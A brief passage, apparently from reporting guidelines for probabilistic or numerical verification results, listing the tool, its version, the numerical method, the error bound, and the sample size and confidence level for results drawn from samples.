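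- The program, its version and the numerical method, such as exact arithmetic, interval iteration or ordinary value iteration.
- The error bound, or a statement that the method gives none. If the probabilities or the result come from samples, the report should also give the number of samples and the confidence level.
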